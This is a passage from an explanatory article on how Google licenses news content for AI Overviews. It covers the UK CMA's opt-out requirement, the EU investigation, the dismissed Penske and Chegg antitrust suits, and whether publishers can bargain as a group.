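Google said separate crawlers would be expensive and bring users no tangible benefit. The CMA decided that separate crawlers and the controls would work about equally well, and chose the controls as more proportionate. It pointed out that Google could pass pages between its own systems even with separate crawlers, so someone would have to monitor its conduct either way. This is a reasonable answer on enforcement, but publishers still lose a way to check part of Google's conduct themselves.

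Google also opposed separate controls for training and grounding outside Search. It argued that publishers could "free-ride" by allowing grounding, which can bring them traffic, while refusing the training that makes the AI possible. Publishers could reply that Google has profited from their articles without paying for training. The CMA didn't require separate controls, so a publisher using Google-Extended still has to accept or refuse training and grounding together.

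#### Will the CMA make Google pay?

The requirement doesn't set a price or oblige Google to negotiate, but the CMA said when announcing it that the opt-out would put publishers "in a stronger position to negotiate content deals with Google". In theory, a publisher that can withdraw its articles can ask Google to pay for them.

This only works if Google believes the publisher might withdraw. Some respondents to the CMA's consultation said that AI Overviews had become so prominent that publishers might feel unable to leave. The Daily Mail's parent company, DMG Media, and the consumer group Which? were among those asking the regulator to speed up its work on fair terms, including payment. The CMA still thought the opt-out would help, but promised to monitor whether publishers were getting fair payment.

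The regulator's chief executive, Sarah Cardell, repeated the promise in a letter to a parliamentary committee on 13 July. She wrote that if publishers did not get a fair exchange, the CMA would bring forward further measures, "including work on payment for content if needed". That gives a British publisher some reason to wait, or at least to sign only a short contract. But Cardell gave no date, and a publisher that waits gets no fee in the meantime.

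The CMA will look at how many publishers use the opt-out and what deals they make with Google, but both will be hard to interpret. Low use of the opt-out could mean that publishers are happy with AI Overviews or that they can't afford to leave. A growing number of contracts could mean that publishers have more bargaining power or that they need the money, and the CMA would have to see the prices to tell which.

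Google's reported threat to exclude publishers that opt out raises a similar problem. One of the powers the CMA used to impose the requirement lets it prevent Google from "requiring or incentivising" publishers to use its AI features alongside ordinary search. A publisher could argue that making a payment conditional on staying in AI Overviews is such an incentive. Google could answer that it is paying for content, which the CMA hopes it will do.

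### The European Commission's investigation

The European Commission, the EU's competition regulator, opened an investigation into Google's use of online content for AI in December 2025, the month Google launched the pilot. According to The Keyword's *Google tests AI-powered article overviews with publishers*, one question is whether Google compensates publishers fairly. The article suggests that the pilot could be part of Google's plan to address such concerns. But the investigation can't have been the original cause of the pilot, because Google had been planning one since at least July.

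The investigation covers AI Overviews, AI Mode and Google's use of YouTube creators' videos to train AI, according to CBINEWS's *英国监管机构命令谷歌为发布商提供AI概览退出选项* (2026). Officials were concerned that publishers couldn't keep their content out of the two search features. CBINEWS notes that the new opt-out may help Google respond to this concern, though it wouldn't settle whether Google owes anything to publishers that stay in.

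A decision against Google could give European publishers a better deal than any of them could negotiate alone. However, the European Commission has no legal deadline for finishing an antitrust investigation, and Google could challenge the decision in court. A publisher that needs money for next year's budget can't count on a better deal arriving in time.

### Lawsuits over AI Overviews

Penske Media, which owns *Rolling Stone*, *Variety* and *Billboard*, sued Google under American antitrust law, arguing that Google was using its power in search to obtain articles for AI summaries without paying. The education company Chegg had already brought a similar case. Judge Amit Mehta dismissed both on 30 September 2026, writing that the claims "fail to get out of the starting gate", according to *Judge dismisses Chegg, Penske antitrust suits over Google AI Overviews* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

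The central problem was the old exchange of articles for visits, in which Penske and Chegg said they let Google use their content for free and expected search traffic in return. *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed* (Bryant, 2026) quotes Mehta's reply that "an expectation is not an agreement" and that this was simply how a search engine works.

That undermined the main antitrust theories, as 久遠 (2026), in *グーグルのAI Overviews訴訟、米連邦地裁がCheggとPenske Mediaの請求を却下*, explains:

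- **Reciprocal dealing** means that one company will deal with another only if it gets something else in return. Here that would mean Google sending visitors only to publishers that supplied its AI. The companies had not shown an agreement on those terms.
- **Tying** means making somebody who wants one product take another as well. The companies had not shown that the AI summaries were a separate product from Search.
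- **Attempted monopolisation** requires a clearly defined market that the defendant is trying to take over. Mehta found their definition too vague.

The judge did not consider the plaintiffs' claims under state law. He had ruled in 2024 that Google illegally maintained a monopoly in search, so publishers evidently need to prove more than Google's dominance.

The judgment was publishers' second major setback of the year, according to Rao's *Are AI Overviews killing websites?* (2026). In March, a court had ruled against two small news publishers that alleged Google had become "America's largest news publisher". One plaintiff, Andrew Bagley, complained that Google was taking advantage of reporting that he and others had paid for, according to CJR's *The Identity Crisis Coming for News SEO* (2026).

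These rulings don't decide whether Google's AI infringes copyright. In a copyright case, a court would decide whether Google may copy and use the articles this way, and Google would argue fair use. Publishers were bringing more legal action over AI training in October 2026, according to the Reuters story published by BNN Bloomberg. Such a case could end in a large payment, but a publisher might spend years on it and lose.

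Suing can also help a publisher get a better contract, as *Folha de S. Paulo*'s settlement with OpenAI suggests, but only if the threat is credible. The antitrust threat against Google has been weaker in the US since Mehta's ruling. The ruling probably doesn't explain much of the pilot's growth so far, because Google announced the pilot's 400 publications only 15 days later, and most of them must have been negotiating before then.

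### Can publishers bargain as a group?

Publishers could get higher fees by negotiating together, because Google can replace one newspaper far more easily than all of them. Suppose ten publishers like the invented one cover the same subjects, and Google offers each of them $100,000. If one refuses, Google can still use the other nine. Each would gain $52,000 by accepting, after subtracting its $48,000 loss, so all ten sign. If they could credibly threaten to withdraw together, Google might pay each of them $500,000.

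The group would be hard to keep together. If nine of ten publishers withdrew, Google might pay the tenth handsomely to stay, because it would be the only source left. Knowing this, the other nine may hesitate to withdraw. Competition law is another obstacle, since it generally stops rival companies from agreeing on prices unless the law makes an exception.

SPUR, a publisher coalition on AI standards founded by David Buttle, the critic of Google's earlier news deals, is one current attempt at collective action. Shared standards could help publishers describe which uses of their work they allow and make licences easier to compare. This is more modest than negotiating a single price, and each member can still accept whatever Google offers it.

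Buttle thinks Google is trying to avoid that larger negotiation. Abu-Fadel reported that he told Digiday Google wants to send publishers just enough traffic that they voluntarily keep their content in its AI products. This might work because a publisher like the one in the example, with $134,000 of traffic at stake, has a reason to stay in AI Overviews even if it has lost five times as much to them.

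Legislators could remove the problem by requiring AI companies to license news. Two respondents to the UK consultation, Todd Davies and Spencer Cohen, argued for a mandatory scheme because they expected an opt-out to fail. According to the CMA, they cited the 2019 European Union law behind Google's Extended News Previews payments, arguing that Google's superior bargaining power had undermined publishers' right to refuse or demand a fee. The payments suggest that the right had some value, but it didn't give publishers equal power to set the price.

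### What publishers say about joining

Participants mostly describe the pilot as an opportunity, and none has publicly said that it joined because refusing would achieve nothing. Sam Felix, who runs strategic partnerships at CNN, said Google's tools would help it "explore new ways to discover and engage audiences". CNN also told Reuters that the deal fits its strategy of protecting its intellectual property. Licensing can support that strategy because a company that accepts payment for one use is asserting that other uses need its permission too.

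The Financial Times emphasised principle more than Forbes, which Nina Gould said gets paid and expects to gain insights. The FT's chief executive, Jon Slade, said Google recognised "the things that matter to us in a licensing arrangement", although he did not say what they were. He hoped such deals would move money from organisations that produce copies and clickbait to those that do original reporting, Tobitt reported.

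These statements come from announcements and conference speeches, where executives have good reason to praise a new partner. The calculation above may have mattered more in private. Publishers would also be unwise to admit it in public, because saying they have no better option would invite Google to offer less next time.

Critics dispute that this is a partnership. Jessie Willms, who co-founded *WTF Is SEO?*, a newsletter about search for newsrooms, told CJR of a growing sentiment that "Google is not a partner but a competitor". She said publishers used to trade their content for visibility, but Google now repackages it and sends them few meaningful clicks. Her co-founder, Shelby Blackley of The Athletic, said it felt "almost like all control is being taken away". Both were also responding to Google's experiments with rewriting publishers' headlines, which a pilot contract might not stop.

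Some publishers have joined the pilot and also asked a regulator, the CMA, for more power over Google. *The Guardian* was among the first partners in December 2025. In a consultation that opened the following month, its parent company told the CMA that publishers needed control over AI training to strengthen their bargaining position. The *Financial Times*, which joined in February, made the same argument.
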